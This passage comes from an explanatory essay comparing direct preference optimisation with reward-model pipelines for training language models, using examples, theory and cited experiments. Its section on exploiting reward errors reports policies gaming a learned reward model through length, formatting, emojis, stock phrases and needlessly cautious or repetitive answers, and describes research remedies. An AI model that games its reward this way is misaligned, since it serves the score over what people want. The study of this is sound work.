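where the sum covers every complete response that begins this way. Suppose responses have two tokens. Those that begin with X can score 2 or 0, and those that begin with Y always score 1, with two possible endings in each case. Then $Q$ is 2.13 for X and 1.69 for Y, so the best policy starts with X 61 per cent of the time. The reward model only has to score finished responses, but the policy's first choice depends on all four of them. The summaries in the experiment could run to 53 tokens, which makes the number of possible endings enormous. DPO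 has to learn these sums from the comparisons, whereas the two-stage pipeline approximates them in its second stage by sampling, which costs computing power but no human labels.

### Tests of the explanation

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do it about as well as a large one. In best-of-N tests on summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose nearly as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no clear improvement, but increasing the size of the policy did help. These results fit the explanation, but a shortage of labels could produce the same pattern, since a larger reward model can't learn preferences that the comparisons don't reveal.

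If this explanation is right, online DPO should also lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote summaries of at most two words, which left little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and an extra round of online DPO raised this to 23.2 per cent, a much smaller gain than on full summaries.

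The other task kept the usual length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. The reward model never had the reference for a new post, so judging perfectly would have required inferring the reference text, and a model that could infer it could also write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and the extra round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

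Both predictions came true, which is the best evidence for the explanation, but each result also has a possible simpler cause. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post may include many duplicates, which would leave the reward model few distinct summaries to rank. And a reward model that has to predict the wording of a hidden reference may be inaccurate, which would make its labels of little use under any theory.

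With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the comparisons would then determine every choice the policy has to make. In the earlier version, online DPO's lead stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the dataset size. They point out that this is compatible with their explanation if summarising needs far more comparisons than they had, but it does not support the explanation. In the later version the lead was six points, so its exact size should not carry much weight.

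### Two changes at once

The evidence comes mainly from one task, with short outputs, models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and an AI judge. The comparison also changes both the source of the summaries and the source of the labels, since offline DPO trained on human-labelled summaries from other models, while online DPO trained on the policy's own summaries with labels from a reward model. A cleaner test would use DPO's implicit reward to label newly generated summaries and then train a second policy on those labels.

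The best-of-N results come close to this test. When Swamy and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's own samples, the win rate rose, even without a separate reward model. Selecting with a separate reward model worked better still. Both the sampling and selection step and the separate reward model therefore seem to matter, although selecting finished summaries is not the same as training a policy on them.

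Work on other tasks also suggests that the source of the samples matters. *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of paper summaries from DAIR.AI's academy, covers a comparison of DPO and GRPO on mathematics with checkable answers and on following instructions. Online and semi-online versions of both methods did about equally well, and all of them strongly outperformed offline training. Semi-online versions update the model that generates the samples only from time to time. In mathematics, a checker can label each new answer correctly, so fresh samples bring new information, and their advantage there can be explained without a theory about learned reward models.

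### When one of the models is too weak

Shi and colleagues approach the question through theory. Their results for unlimited data, some of which came up earlier, also cover the case where both networks are too weak:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy network can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is never worse and sometimes better |
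| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same scores; otherwise either can win |

When the reward model and the policy are too weak in the same way, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and the two-stage pipeline. A limited network has to be inaccurate on some responses, and online sampling makes it accurate on the ones the policy currently produces.

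The example for the second row has three answers. A and B are good and score 1, while C is bad and scores 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy network always gives C the average of the log-probabilities it gives A and B, so it can make C unlikely only by making one of the good answers unlikely too.

With $\beta = 0.1$, two-stage training learns the true scores and then looks for the best available policy. That policy gives almost all the probability to either A or B, which are equally good. Its value after the drift penalty is 0.89.

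DPO stays at the reference policy and produces C a third of the time, for a value of 0.67. When A beats C in a comparison, the update pushes A up and, because of the flaw, also pushes B below C. When B beats C, the update pushes just as hard in the opposite direction. These updates cancel, and comparisons between A and B are evenly split, so the policy doesn't move. Making C much worse would not change this. Two-stage training avoids the problem because the reward model doesn't have this flaw and can score both A and B above C before policy training has to favor one of them.

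The cancellation depends on the data. If comparisons of B with C were twice as common as comparisons of A with C, DPO would rank B first, C second and A last, even though annotators prefer A to C. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes similar failures, in which DPO on a limited network can reverse the order of preferences or end with a worse policy than it started with, depending on which pairs the dataset contains.

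Even an inaccurate reward model can sometimes beat DPO. Another of Shi and colleagues' examples uses the same answers and flawed policy, but the only available reward scores A at 0.1, C at 0 and B at −0.1, which wrongly ranks C, the bad answer, above B, a good one. The resulting policy produces A 67 per cent of the time, C 24 per cent and B 9 per cent, and its value is 0.73, still above DPO's 0.67. The error happens to move the policy away from a bad compromise, but with a different error in the reward, DPO would do better.

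### Fewer comparisons for a simple reward

Swamy and colleagues argue that a simple reward needs less data than a complicated policy, and Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both networks are strong enough. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A method that favours solutions with few active features can estimate this reward with an error that shrinks like

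$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For the policy, the error is at least of order $d/n$. The policy's score for the first token has to include the expected value of what the second token could add, just as in the example with X and Y, and this extra term can depend on all $d$ features.

If there are $d = 10{,}000$ features and only $k = 10$ matter, estimating the reward roughly takes on the order of $k \log d \approx 92$ comparisons, while estimating the policy takes on the order of 10,000. These figures leave out constants, so only their ratio of about 100 is meaningful.

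The error bound for the reward falls more slowly with $n$ than the bound for the policy, so in this example the bounds guarantee the two-stage pipeline an advantage only up to about a million comparisons. Searching over every small set of features is slower, but its error is of order $k \log d / n$, which keeps the advantage for any number of comparisons. The proof assumes that both methods are given the correct values for the second token.

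Experiments with GPT-2 Large support the direction of the result. Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. As the data became scarcer, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. These tests show that the effect can occur with real text, but GPT-2 Large is small by current standards, so they don't show how large the effect is in a modern system.

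### Why robots gave the opposite result

In the control experiments, direct methods such as OPPO often did better than pipelines with a learned reward. Swamy and colleagues' account implies that the reward model should have had the advantage, because judging is probably easier than acting in these tasks too. For example, it's easier to recognise a good backflip than to do one.

Their theorem also requires the second stage to find the best policy for the fitted reward, which is harder in offline control than in text. A language model can write 25 new summaries for the reward model to rank, because adding a token has a known result. A robot policy limited to recorded data cannot try new movements, so an offline algorithm has to estimate their results, and errors in those estimates can outweigh any benefit from a simple reward. The results on An and colleagues' robot-hand task are consistent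 with this, since their direct method beat a standard algorithm that had the true reward.

The rewards also differ. Swamy and colleagues use a reward model that scores the whole summary, while many control pipelines give each step its own score. Part of the direct methods' lead also came from weak baselines, as Hejna and Sadigh showed by re-tuning a reward model. The two sets of results are compatible, because a reward model helps most when the policy can easily generate new behaviour for it to score. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on long tasks, including real robotics, but they did not test this.

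### Exploiting errors in the reward

When the policy searches for high scores, it also searches for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1, the reward model's errors have the same spread, and both follow a normal distribution. The best-scoring of 25 responses will score about 2.8 above average. Half of that comes from quality and half from error, so selection still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. As the responses become more alike, error accounts for a growing share of the top score, as it did with the travel plans.

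This is still the mild case, in which errors are unrelated to quality. If the reward model favours something harmful, training can make responses worse. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a policy is trained against a learned reward, higher scores usually go with better responses early on. With continued optimisation, the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model, and its responses become repetitive or needlessly cautious.

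Their remedy is to build an information bottleneck into the reward model on purpose. The reward model compresses each response into an internal representation $Z$, and training raises

$$I(Z;\text{preference}) - \lambda\, I(Z;\text{response})$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the compression. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict people's choices. The second discards other features of the response, such as a length that happened to go with good answers in the training data. With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained on this reward model did consistently better than those trained on a standard one. Losing information on the way from feedback to policy can therefore be useful, provided that the lost part is irrelevant to what people want.

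Miao and colleagues also found that, across four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses were far from those of the model before reinforcement learning in this compressed representation. They added a penalty for such outliers. However, GPT-4 labeled which responses were exploitative, so the method may miss exploits that GPT-4 also misses.

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses it was fitted to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting, emojis and particular phrases among the patterns that policies exploit. Its method, R2M, updates the reward model during training by giving it the policy's internal activations and retraining only a small part of the reward model after each policy update, which keeps the added computation low.

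R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over RLOO with an ordinary reward model, and by 2.9 to 6.1 points after adjusting for length. On Reddit summaries the gain was 6.3 points. R2M used no new human judgements. For each prompt, the reward model trained on a pair of responses, the ones it had scored highest and lowest. If it wrongly ranked a response with many emojis first, the update would reinforce that mistake. Huang and colleagues' results show that a reward model can benefit from adapting to the policy, but this kind of update cannot replace fresh human comparisons when the ranking is wrong.

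Direct methods also face this danger, since DPO's implicit reward is a fitted score with errors. But offline DPO never searches for new responses with high scores, while a long run of reinforcement learning does so repeatedly. The summarisation experiments did not test this danger thoroughly, because the policy trained on just one batch of its own samples, or on one more batch after offline DPO. They show that a small amount of optimisation against a reward model can improve a policy, but not how much is safe.

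### What AI developers use

Swamy and colleagues observe that the most capable models are almost always trained in two stages, citing the reports on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They add that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also learn from their own fresh samples rather than from a fixed dataset. That kind of training often needs no learned reward model, so it is stronger evidence for online sampling than for fitting a score to human judgements.

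More recent accounts describe several kinds of reward. OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawn GPT-4o update describes a combination of reward signals. Researchers at ByteDance have used both comparisons and scores. Xu and colleagues used a pairwise judge in 2025, while Huang and colleagues, some of whom work there, kept a scalar reward model in 2026 and trained with RLOO and GRPO. Some of the reward models in *RLBFF* write out their assessment, and ArenaRL's judge applies a rubric to pairs.

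All of these recent accounts except OpenAI's are research papers, and a company's products may not use the methods its researchers publish. Still, the accounts share a design. The judge may compare responses, apply a rubric or write an explanation, but the policy usually trains on one number for each response, and it trains on responses it has recently produced. Direct losses fit this design when a reward model or another judge labels the policy's new samples, as in online DPO.
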